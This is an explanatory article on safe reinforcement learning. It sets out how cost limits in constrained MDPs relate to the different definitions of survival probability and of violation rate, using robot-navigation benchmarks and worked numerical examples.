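# Survival probability as a safety measure in constrained reinforcement learning, and its relation to constraint violation rates

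## Rewards, costs and constraints in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also avoid certain things, such as collisions. Researchers usually write this requirement as a limit on the average amount of unsafe behaviour in an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Survival probability is the chance that the agent gets through a stated number of steps without any violation. How the two measures relate depends on details of the usual set-up.

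### A robot in a room with hazards

A small robot has 1,000 time steps to cross a room and reach a marked goal. On the floor are eight circular hazard zones, which the robot can drive through. The set-up follows the *Goal* task from Safety-Gymnasium, a public suite of simulated safety tests, except that in the original a new goal appears whenever the robot reaches the old one.

At each step the robot is in a state, which includes its position, heading and speed and the positions of the goal and hazards. It then takes an action, which for the simplest robot in the suite is two numbers, one for the push forwards or backwards and one for the turn. The simulator returns the next state and a reward. In the *Goal* task the reward is $(D_{last} - D_{now})\beta$, where $D_{last}$ and $D_{now}$ are the distances to the goal before and after the step and $\beta$ is a fixed scale. The robot therefore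 gets a small positive reward for moving closer to the goal and a small negative one for moving away, plus a bonus when it arrives.

*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish et al., 2026) describes the general form of such a problem, the Markov decision process (MDP), as a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s'|s,a)$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there.

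The policy, written $\pi(a|s)$, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, and it is often a neural network. Training changes the policy but not the task. The simulator shuffles the layout of the room at the start of every episode, which keeps the policy from memorising one route. Because the layout varies, the same policy will do better in some episodes than in others.

The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode. Many algorithms use a discounted return, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Discounting keeps the sum finite when an episode has no fixed end. In the paper that introduced the *Safety-Gymnasium* suite, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set $\gamma$ to 0.99 for every algorithm they tested. At that value, a reward 100 steps ahead counts about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps ahead counts less than 1% as much.

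### Costs and the constrained problem

So far, nothing keeps the robot out of the hazards if the shortest route leads through them. Subtracting a penalty from the reward can discourage unsafe behaviour, but someone has to choose the penalty's size. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tested fixed penalties on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle and had to stay inside a narrower safe area. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the robot pursued the reward and incurred very high costs for leaving the safe area, while with a coefficient of 5 it kept those costs low but never learned to earn reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that no formula gives the right penalty for a desired level of safety before training starts. They argue for using a reward for the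 task and a separate cost for unsafe behaviour.

The robot's safe set (the states in which it violates no constraint) is every state in which it is outside the eight circles. Each time step inside a circle is a violation step with a cost of 1, and all other steps have a cost of 0. The cumulative cost of an episode is therefore its number of violation steps. This measures time spent in hazards, so a robot that spends 12 steps in one circle and 8 in another has a cumulative cost of 20 from two mistakes.

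The standard way to combine reward and cost is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to Eitan Altman's 1999 book on the subject. It asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t,a_t)\right] \le d.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the episode (1,000 for the robot), $c$ is the cost and $d$ is the cost limit. $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the expected value, the average over all the episodes that policy $\pi$ could produce. If there are several kinds of unsafe behaviour, each can have its own cost and limit.

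More theoretical work discounts both sums by $\gamma^t$ and extends them over an infinite horizon. This is mostly a convenience for rewards, but it changes what the limit on costs means. A robot that spends a steady 25 steps out of every 1,000 in hazards has an undiscounted cumulative cost of 25 per episode, but its discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ is only about 2.5, and a violation at step 500 adds almost nothing to that total.

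The constraint limits the average cost over episodes, so a single episode can exceed the limit. Suppose the layout never changed and the robot had only two routes, a fast one with 50 violation steps and a slower detour with none. Under a cost limit of 25, the optimal policy for the CMDP chooses each route at random half the time. Its average cost is 25, but half of its episodes have a cost of 50. Altman proved more generally that the optimal policy of a CMDP may have to randomise.

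*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui) compares seven ways to write a safety requirement, including a limit on expected cost and a bound on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. It lists the expected cost limit among the most popular and attributes this largely to mathematical convenience. Cumulative cost has the same form as return, so a weighted sum of reward and cost can be treated like any other reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms can be used with little change.

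### Two ways to train under a cost limit

The Lagrangian method makes direct use of that convenience. The agent maximises its return minus $\lambda$ times its cumulative cost, and the multiplier $\lambda$, a kind of price on violations, changes as training goes on:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\bigr),$$

where $J_c$ is the average cost in recent episodes and $\eta$ is a step size. The price goes up while the policy is over the limit and comes down while it is under.

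Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced by Achiam and colleagues, applies the cost limit in each policy update. It uses episodes run with the current policy to estimate how a change would affect return and cost. It then picks the change that most increases estimated return while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, inside a "trust region". If no such change exists, CPO takes a recovery step that aims only to lower cost.

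The trust region is there because the estimates are good only nearby. As *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) spells out, the estimated return agrees with the true one in value and in slope at the current policy, and further away there is no such agreement. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the damage: after an update that solves this problem exactly, the expected discounted cost is at most

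$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the trust region and $\epsilon$ is the largest shift in expected future cost, over all states, from following the new policy's choice of action for one step. The bound is loose. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the settings Ji and colleagues used for CPO, the factor in front of $\epsilon$ is about 1,400, while a discounted cost made up of ones and zeros can never exceed 100. The practical algorithm also approximates the update, so its safety record has to come from experiments.

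In the original experiments, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and held it there, whereas a Lagrangian-type method with the same trust region often overshot or overcorrected on the way. A competent optimiser should be expected to bring the cost to the limit, because when the faster route passes through hazards, a policy allowed 25 violation steps can collect more reward by using them, and neither method gives it an incentive to use fewer.

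### How an episode goes on or ends

What a given cumulative cost means also depends on what happens at the moment the robot enters a hazard.

In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, a robot that enters a circular hazard incurs a cost, but the episode continues. The robot still earns reward for progress toward the goal, and it can enter the same hazard again. The documentation lists only one way for an episode to end, which is reaching the limit of 1,000 steps.

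Other tasks end at the first violation, as a drone's flight does when it hits the ground. In an MDP, the violation moves the process into an absorbing failure state, which it never leaves. Kushwaha and colleagues mention combining such a state with a heavy penalty as a way to encode a constraint that must hold at every step. Each episode can then contain at most one violation step, and the agent loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. If that reward is positive, losing it deters violations even without a penalty.

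An episode can also stop because it reaches a time limit. Researchers call this truncation, and unlike termination, it isn't caused by anything that happens to the robot. Both can occur in the same task. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) points out that *Ant*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Humanoid*, four standard tests in which simulated bodies learn to move, have a natural terminal condition as well as a default limit of 1,000 steps. Software therefore reports the two separately. OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, runs these tasks through its *Safety Gymnasium Environment* interface, which returns one flag for "terminated" and another for "truncated" at every step.

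The difference between termination and truncation matters for learning because most algorithms judge an action partly by an estimate of what will follow it. The target for the action's value is the immediate reward plus $\gamma$ times the estimated value of the next state. Using this estimate in the target is called bootstrapping. The second term should be zero after a true termination, since no further rewards are possible. If the episode was only truncated, the term should stay, at least when the task itself has no deadline, because the agent could have gone on to collect more reward. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) tested this in a small grid world with two goals of different value. When the agent kept bootstrapping from the states it was in when time ran out, it learned to head for the more valuable goal every time, which is the best policy without a deadline.

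Some recent methods represent termination in the learning objective without ending the episode in the simulator. In the experiments of *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a violation never resets the simulated robot, but the learning objective gives less weight to everything that comes after it. The robot keeps producing data, while the agent learns as though the episode had partly ended.

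### What Safety-Gymnasium measures

Safety-Gymnasium grew out of Safety Gym, which Ray and colleagues built at OpenAI. They proposed three measures of an algorithm: average return per episode, average cumulative cost per episode, and cost per step over all of training. They rank any agent that exceeds the cost limit below any agent that keeps to it, and compare agents within the limit by return and by cost rate during training. A finished policy that averages 24 violation steps therefore satisfies the constraint just as well as one that averages none.

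The usual cost limit is 25 per episode. Ji and colleagues applied it to all their algorithms, and in an episode of 1,000 steps it allows the robot to spend 2.5% of its time in hazards. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer and much faster benchmark, still uses this limit. It averages the undiscounted cost over 128 test episodes and counts a policy as safe if the result is below 25.

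Ji and colleagues report the following results for the simplest robot in the eight-hazard version of the *Goal* task. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore costs, and "Lagrangian" marks the versions with a multiplier.

| Algorithm | Average return | Average cost per episode | Within the limit of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 26.3 | 48.2 | no |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 37.6 | no |
| CPO | 20.5 | 27.4 | no |
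| TRPO-Lagrangian | 19.0 | 22.9 | yes |

The averages come from only ten rounds of evaluation over several random seeds, so the gap between CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian may be partly noise. One task is also not enough to show which method is better. Over the 18 constrained tasks of the older suite, Ray and colleagues found that CPO overshot the limit by 59% as much as unconstrained PPO did, against 2 to 3% for the two Lagrangian methods. This is nearly the opposite of how CPO performed in its original experiments. The Lagrangian methods gave up more return to stay closer to the limit, keeping between a quarter and a third of PPO's return, while CPO kept 78%.

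The TRPO-Lagrangian policy in the table meets the benchmark's cost limit, but it spends an average of about 23 steps per episode inside a hazard. That average would be the same whether those steps were spread across all episodes or concentrated in a few, so meeting the limit doesn't determine how likely a policy is to finish an episode without a violation.

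## What survival probability means

Survival probability can mean the chance that a policy finishes an episode without a violation. Researchers also use this term, or a variant such as "safety probability", for several other quantities. The quantities differ in the time horizon they cover and in whether every violation counts as a failure, so the same robot can score 0 on one of them and 0.91 on another.

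### Survival over a fixed number of steps

Fixed-horizon survival is the strict sense of the term. It is the probability that every state from time 0 to time $T$ lies in the safe set $\mathcal{C}$:

$$S(T) = \Pr_\pi(s_0 \in \mathcal{C},\; s_1 \in \mathcal{C},\; \dots,\; s_T \in \mathcal{C}).$$

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) calls a policy $(1-\delta)$-safe if its survival probability is at least $1-\delta$. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses the same definition for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and notes that this requirement is not equivalent to a limit on expected cumulative cost.

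The difference from cumulative cost is easiest to see when survival is written as a product. Let $\mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{C}}(s)$ be 1 if state $s$ is in the safe set and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying these indicators over an episode gives 1 if every state was safe and 0 otherwise, and the average over all possible episodes is the survival probability:

$$S(T) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T} \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{C}}(s_t)\right].$$

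Survival probability counts an episode with one violation step and an episode with 300 as one failure each, because the product of per-step safety indicators stays at 0 after the first violation. A sum of costs, by contrast, keeps growing with each further violation.

In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) contrast this requirement on the whole trajectory with "stage-wise" constraints, which limit the probability of being unsafe at each step. A robot with a 99.9% chance of being safe at each step can still be more likely than not to violate a constraint within 1,000 steps.

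Survival also has a recursion, which makes it possible to compute the probability without listing every trajectory. To survive $k$ more steps, the robot must be safe now and then survive $k-1$ steps from wherever it lands:

$$V_0(s) = \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{C}}(s), \qquad V_k(s) = \mathbb{1}_{\mathcal{C}}(s)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[V_{k-1}(s')\bigr].$$

Suppose a robot has two safe states, on open floor and beside a hazard. From open floor, it stays there with probability 0.9 and moves beside the hazard with probability 0.1. From beside the hazard, it returns to open floor with probability 0.5, stays put with probability 0.3 and drives into the hazard with probability 0.2. With one step left, the survival probability is therefore 1 from open floor and 0.8 from beside the hazard. With two steps left, it is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.98$ from open floor and $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.8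 = 0.74$ from beside the hazard. The probabilities for each additional step are calculated from the previous ones in the same way.

| Steps left | Survival from open floor | Survival from beside the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.980 | 0.740 |
| 3 | 0.956 | 0.712 |
| 4 | 0.932 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.673 |

These numbers describe one fixed policy. If the recursion instead picks the safest action in every state, it gives the highest survival probability that any policy could reach from each state. Schmid and colleagues use both versions. The second is a quick test of whether any policy can meet a survival constraint, which requires the survival probability to be at least a given level.

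The recursion gives a separate survival probability for each starting state, whereas the definitions used by Chen, Subramanian and Paternain and by Mestres and colleagues also average over starting states. For the robot whose room changes every episode, an average survival probability of 0.9 could mean 0.9 in every room, or certain survival in nine rooms out of ten and certain failure in the tenth.

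### Hazard, the survival curve and mean time to failure

Plotting $S(T)$ against $T$ gives the survival curve. The curve can never rise, because an episode that has failed by step 100 has also failed by step 200. How steeply it falls depends on the hazard, the probability of a first violation at the next step given none so far:

$$h_t = 1 - \frac{S(t+1)}{S(t)}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad S(T) = S(0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}(1-h_t).$$

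In the simplest case, a robot starts in a safe state and has a constant hazard of 0.001, which is a one-in-a-thousand chance of violating the constraint at each step. Its probability of surviving 100 steps is $0.999^{100}$, or about 0.90. Because the risk recurs at every step, this probability falls to about 0.37 over 1,000 steps and to less than 0.01 over 5,000.

Real hazards need not be constant. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) consider an agent that faces a different hazard in each episode and doesn't know it in advance. If the hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean $k$, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is $1/(1+kT)$. With a mean hazard of 0.001, survival is 0.5 over 1,000 steps and 0.17 over 5,000, well above the figures for a constant hazard of 0.001. Survival is higher because the dangerous episodes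 tend to fail early, so the ones still running are increasingly the safe ones. Something similar could happen when some room layouts are harder than others. Assuming a constant hazard would then make long episodes look more dangerous than they are.

The hazard rate also depends on where the robot is. In the two-state example, a robot that starts beside the hazard has hazard rates of 0.2, 0.075 and 0.038 over its first three steps. A robot that starts on open floor has rates of 0, 0.02 and 0.024. Both sequences approach 0.026.

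*EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is typical. The recursion applies the same linear operation at every step, and after enough steps, each further one multiplies the survival probability by the same factor. That factor is the operation's dominant eigenvalue, which is 0.974 in the example. The starting state still scales the survival curve up or down, but it doesn't affect this factor. The result requires, among other things, that the robot can get from any safe state to any other without failing on the way, which would not hold in a room with a sealed-off corner.

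The mean time to failure, the average number of steps until the first violation, also summarises a survival curve. It is 0 in a failed state and otherwise follows the recursion $m(s) = 1 + \mathbb{E}_\pi[m(s')]$, which gives 40 steps from open floor and 30 from beside the hazard. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, use this measure for machines that will certainly fall eventually but may walk for a very long time first. One of their models is a rimless wheel with eight spokes that rolls down an uneven slope and fails when it is too slow to tip onto the next spoke. On a slope averaging 8 degrees, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees from one step to the next, the mean time to failure was about 643,600 steps. The eigenvalue they report implies survival of about 99.8% over 1,000 steps and 21% over a million.

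Most episodes can fail before the mean time to failure. With a constant hazard of 0.001 per step, the mean is 1,000 steps, but half of episodes have failed by step 693 and only 37% last 1,000 steps. *Mesh Based Analysis of Low Fractal Dimension Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2020) reports 2,500 simulated runs of a walking policy subjected to random pushes. The walker took 85 steps on average before failing, with a standard deviation of 80, which is about the spread a constant hazard would produce.

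The mean time to failure doesn't determine the survival curve. Suppose one policy always fails at step 1,000, while another fails immediately in half of its episodes and at step 2,000 in the rest. Both have a mean time to failure of 1,000 steps, but the probability of surviving 900 steps is 1 for the first policy and 0.5 for the second.

### The probability of ever failing

Some definitions set no time limit at all. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the risk of a state $x$ under policy $\pi$ as the probability of ever reaching a set $\Phi$ of error states:

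$$\rho^\pi(x) = \Pr_\pi(\exists\, i:\; x_i \in \Phi \mid x_0 = x).$$

An episode ends when the agent reaches an error state or a harmless final state, such as a goal. Risk is 1 in an error state and 0 in a harmless final state. In any other state, it is the expected risk of the next state.

Geibel and Wysotzki also show how to express this probability as a cumulative cost. The agent incurs a cost of 1 when it reaches an error state, which ends the episode. The total is either 0 or 1, so its average is the probability of failing. This works only because the agent incurs the cost at most once and there is no discounting. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* task, the robot incurs a cost for every step it spends in a hazard, so the average total cost is not the probability of failing.

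Without a time limit, survival probability depends heavily on whether the agent can reach a safe terminal state. Geibel and Wysotzki computed the lowest-risk policy for a six-by-six grid world in which 21% of moves went in an unintended direction. The policy headed for the goals even though the calculation ignored reward, because an agent that has reached a goal can no longer fail.

Over an unlimited horizon, a robot with a constant hazard of 0.001 per step has a risk of 1, since $0.999^T$ shrinks towards 0 as $T$ grows, and so does a robot with a constant hazard of one in a billion. Schmid and colleagues note that the probability of surviving an infinite trajectory is zero under mild assumptions about the system. Jang and colleagues object to the measure for that reason, because states that all score 0 can't be ranked by safety. Their eigenvalue avoids the problem by measuring how fast survival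 probability falls. Survival probability over an unlimited horizon is useful mainly when the robot can finish its task or reach a region where it is permanently safe.

For a task of fixed length, risk and fixed-horizon survival probability can each be calculated from the other. Geibel and Wysotzki's second application was a tank that feeds a chemical separation column. The liquid's level and composition had to have at least a given probability of staying within limits at every step of a fixed-length run. Control theory calls this a joint chance constraint. The process stopped at the first violation or at the final step, so its risk was one minus its survival probability.

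An agent can have low risk and still accomplish nothing. Geibel and Wysotzki mention earlier work in planning that defined "safety" as the probability of reaching a goal. By that definition, a robot that stays in a safe corner forever has a safety of 0, even though its risk is also 0.

### Discounted survival

Discounted survival replaces the fixed horizon with a weighted average over all horizons:

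$$S_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\Pr_\pi(\text{no violation through step } t).$$

The weights add up to 1 and are the probabilities of a hypothetical random stopping time, where the episode has a $1-\gamma$ chance of stopping at each step regardless of what the robot does. Discounted survival is the probability that the robot has had no violation by the time the episode stops. Fedus and colleagues similarly describe the ordinary discount factor as the probability that an episode continues for another step. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) lets the chance of stopping vary over time, so that any resulting curve for the probability that the episode is still running can be used to discount rewards. The discount factor describes only this hypothetical stopping, so a value of 0.99 doesn't mean that a policy is 99% safe.

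With a constant hazard $h$, the sum simplifies to

$$S_\gamma = \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma(1-h)},$$

which is about 0.91 for $h = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. The clock has a 1% chance of stopping the episode at each step and the robot has a 0.1% chance of failing, so the clock comes first about ten times out of eleven. Strict survival over 1,000 steps is only 0.37 for the same robot. The gap arises because the clock stops after about 100 steps on average, and horizons beyond 1,000 steps get less than 0.01% of the weight. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 lowers discounted survival to 0.50.

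The short effective horizon can also reverse the ranking of two policies. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, describes a policy that is perfectly safe until step $m$ and then certain to fail. Its discounted survival is $1-\gamma^m$. With failure at step 500 and $\gamma = 0.99$, this is 0.993, higher than the constant-hazard robot's 0.91. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, however, the policy never survives, while the robot survives more than a third of the time. High discounted survival therefore does not guarantee high survival at every horizon, although the converse holds.

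Geibel and Wysotzki define a discounted risk, which counts a failure at step $i$ as $\gamma^i$ instead of 1 and equals one minus discounted survival. Discounted risk can never exceed the true, undiscounted risk, so an agent that compares it with a safety threshold may accept a policy that is too dangerous. As a compromise, they suggest learning with the discounted risk but checking the threshold with the undiscounted risk.

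### Soft survival

In all the definitions so far, a single violation counts as a complete failure, however small it is. Soft survival makes the penalty depend on the violation's size. In the model that Milosevic and colleagues use in their experiments, a step with violation size $c(s,a)$ has the continuation probability

$$\alpha(s,a) = e^{-\lambda c(s,a)}.$$

The modelled process always continues after a step without a violation. A violation may end it, and a larger violation is more likely to do so. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly violations reduce survival and is unrelated to the multiplier in the Lagrangian method. An episode survives only if the process continues at every step, so the per-step probabilities of continuing multiply. An episode whose violations up to step $t$ total $G_t$ therefore survives with probability $e^{-\lambda G_t}$, and soft survival is the average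 of this probability over episodes. Milosevic and colleagues evaluate it at the random stopping time, so their measure is both soft and discounted.

If every violation by the constant-hazard robot has size 1, and the chance of one stays at 0.001 per step even after earlier violations, its strict survival over 1,000 steps is 0.37. The same behaviour gives a higher soft survival, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the final value that Milosevic and colleagues used on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, each violation has a 41% chance of being forgiven, and soft survival is 0.55. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the value they used for simulated walking, soft survival is 0.83.

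Survival in this model refers to an imaginary process, not to the robot staying upright. In the walking experiments, one constraint was that the force between foot and ground should not exceed 1.3 times body weight. A walker that reaches 1.8 times its body weight has a violation size of 0.5 and therefore a 90% chance of continuing for that step. Whether or not the imaginary process continues, the walker hasn't fallen and the simulation goes on. Milosevic and colleagues measured a soft survival of 0.69 for a simulated walker with 22 muscles, trained with limits on speed, force, joint strain and muscle use. Its episodes still lasted 922 steps on average out of a possible 1,000, so 0.69 is far below its chance of staying upright until the random stopping time.

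Soft survival is never lower than strict survival over the same horizon, so it can overstate the probability of avoiding every violation. The two are equal if $\alpha$ is 0 for every violation, a rule that Milosevic and colleagues call hard continuation. The exponential model approaches this rule as $\lambda$ grows, but how large $\lambda$ must be depends on the smallest violation that matters. To reduce the continuation probability to 1%, $\lambda$ must be about 4.6 for a violation of size 1 and about 460 for one of size 0.01. Recording violations in centimetres instead of metres also changes the result unless $\lambda$ is rescaled to match.

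Milosevic and colleagues also derive a bound that allows a partial translation back. If every violation has size at least $b$, then

$$\Pr(\text{at least one violation}) \;\le\; \frac{1 - \text{soft survival}}{1 - e^{-\lambda b}}.$$

For violations of size 1, a soft survival of 0.95 guarantees a strict survival of at least 0.92 over the same horizon when $\lambda = 0.9$, but only 0.72 when $\lambda = 0.2$.

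### Reading a survival figure

The robot with a constant hazard of 0.001 can therefore have any of the following survival figures, all of them correct.

| Definition | Survival |
|---|---|
| Strict, 100 steps | 0.90 |
| Strict, 1,000 steps | 0.37 |
| Strict, unlimited horizon | 0 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$ | 0.91 |
| Discounted, $\gamma = 0.999$ | 0.50 |
| Soft, 1,000 steps, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.55 |
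| Soft and discounted, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\lambda = 0.9$ | 0.94 |

A survival probability has no clear meaning without the definition of survival and the horizon, or the values of $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ where these replace the horizon or soften the definition. Two policies with a reported survival probability of 0.9 may differ greatly in safety. The length of a step also matters, since 1,000 steps last 10 seconds for a controller that acts 100 times a second and almost 17 minutes for one that acts once a second.

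Papers don't always supply these details. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) defines a "safety probability" as the chance that every state in a window of future time steps is safe, but doesn't specify the window's length. It also uses an unusual definition of a safe state, which requires only that the expected discounted cost from that state onwards stay within a limit, so a robot can incur some cost without ever leaving the safe set. A high safety probability therefore doesn't rule out violations, even though the formula looks almost the same as the strict definition.

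In medical applications, "survival probability" usually means the probability that a patient lives. This can match the strict definition if death is the only violation and both use the same horizon. But a treatment policy may also have limits on doses or blood pressure, and a patient can survive many violations of those.

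## What a violation rate says about survival

Researchers usually report a violation rate instead of a survival probability, but the term covers several quantities. Only the share of episodes with at least one violation converts directly into a survival probability. The others bound it, often loosely.

### Five kinds of violation rate

Suppose a robot runs ten episodes of 1,000 steps each under a cost limit of 25. It avoids every hazard in eight episodes, spends 10 steps in a hazard in the ninth, and spends 240 steps in hazards in the tenth. Its average cumulative cost is 25. Researchers could describe these ten episodes with any of the following figures.

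| Measure | What it counts | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step violation rate | Violation steps out of all steps | 2.5% |
| Failing-episode rate | Episodes with at least one violation | 20% |
| Limit-exceedance probability | Episodes with a cumulative cost above 25 | 10% |
| Share of epochs over the limit | Batches of training episodes with an average cost above 25 | 0% |
| Excess cost in training | Average cost above 25, as a fraction of 25 | 0 |

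The last two rows treat the ten episodes as one epoch, a batch of episodes that the agent collects between rounds of training.

*Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022) calls the per-step violation rate the "episodic cost rate" when measured over a test episode and the "total cost rate" when measured over the whole of training. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, call the training version the "cost rate".

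The fraction of episodes that fail is one minus the survival probability, so the ten episodes suggest a survival probability of about 0.8 over 1,000 steps. Mestres and colleagues plot the failing fraction as the "violation rate per episode". *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) calls it the "violation rate" and measures it over 100 evaluation episodes by default.

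When the episodes come from training, the same calculation gives an average over many policies, because the policy changes throughout training. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines its violation rate as the share of training episodes in which the agent takes at least one forbidden action. With the paper's method, the rate fell to nearly zero as training went on, so an average that includes the early episodes would make the final policy look more dangerous than it is.

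"Violation rate" can also mean the limit-exceedance probability. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the term for the share of training episodes whose cumulative cost exceeds the allowed limit. The robot's ninth episode, with 10 violation steps, is a success by this definition. A policy that spent exactly 20 steps in hazards in every episode would have a violation rate of 0 and a survival probability of 0. The measure does give an upper bound on survival, because every episode that exceeds the limit contains a violation. If 10% of episodes exceed it, survival is at most 0.9. With a limit of zero, the limit-exceedance probability equals the failing-episode rate.

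The theoretical papers *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* and *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) define "violation probability" as the chance that an episode's discounted cumulative cost exceeds a limit. If each step's cost is at most 1, the discounted costs from step $H$ onwards add up to at most $\gamma^H/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.66 at $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 500$. With a limit of 1, an episode would therefore not count as a violation if a robot avoided hazards for 500 steps, then drove into one and never left.

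*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures "violation frequency", the share of training epochs, excluding the first 30% of training, in which the average episode cost is over the limit. This measure suits the paper's purpose, which is to find out how often an algorithm drifts over its limit and how quickly it returns. It has little to do with survival, since an epoch with an average cost just below the limit counts as safe even if every episode in it contains a violation.

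Tomilin and colleagues also record how far an algorithm goes over the limit. Their "cumulative violation" is the average excess over the limit during training, divided by the limit, so a policy with a steady average cost of 37.5 under a limit of 25 would score 0.5. This measure can reveal differences that don't appear in the final results. On a task where a simulated humanoid must keep to a speed limit, an algorithm called P3O exceeded the cost limit by more than 100% on average during training, although its final policy complied. On two other tasks, the algorithms they compared stayed within the limit throughout, but only in the sense that their average costs stayed below 25.

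A guarantee of safety in every episode can still be a limit on an average. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy their algorithm uses during training satisfies the safety constraint. This constraint limits expected cumulative cost, and they leave requirements on individual states to future work.

### From violation steps to survival

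The per-step violation rate and the average cumulative cost are the most common of these figures, and simple arithmetic connects them to survival. Let $n$ be the number of steps in an episode, $N$ the number of violation steps, and $S$ the probability that $N = 0$. Episodes without a violation add nothing to the average of $N$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = (1-S)\;\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1].$$

The average number of violation steps per episode is the failing-episode rate times the average number in a failing episode. For the ten episodes above, this is $0.2 \times 125 = 25$.

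A failing episode has at least 1 violation step and at most $n$. Putting these two extremes into the equation gives

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N]}{n} \;\le\; 1-S \;\le\; \min(1,\, \mathbb{E}[N]).$$

The failing-episode rate is at least the per-step violation rate, and the two are equal only if the robot violates the constraint at every step of every failing episode. The failing-episode rate equals $\mathbb{E}[N]$, the expected number of violation steps per episode, if every failing episode has exactly one violation step.

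Consider a policy that averages one violation step per episode of 1,000 steps. Its per-step violation rate is 0.1%, so 99.9% of its steps are safe. Its survival probability depends on how the violation steps are distributed:

- If every episode has exactly one violation step, survival is 0.
- If each step has an independent 0.1% chance of being a violation, survival is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 0.37.
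- If a robot that enters a hazard always takes 50 steps to get out, violations come in bursts of 50. An average of one violation step per episode then means one burst every 50 episodes, and survival is about 0.98.
- If one episode in 1,000 consists entirely of violation steps and the rest have none, survival is 0.999.

The right-hand column below shows the same calculation for a policy that uses up the usual cost limit of 25. The third row assumes at most one burst per episode.

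| Distribution of violation steps | Survival, average of 1 | Survival, average of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number in every episode | 0 | 0 |
| Independent steps | 0.37 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| Bursts of 50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Failing episodes entirely in violation | 0.999 | 0.975 |

A policy with an average cost of 25 can therefore have any survival probability from 0 to 0.975. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy that met the limit in the Safety-Gymnasium results had an average cost of 22.9, so its survival probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.977. A cost limit $d$ below 1 guarantees a survival probability of at least $1-d$, but a limit of 1 or higher guarantees nothing about survival, because a policy can meet it and still have a violation in every episode.

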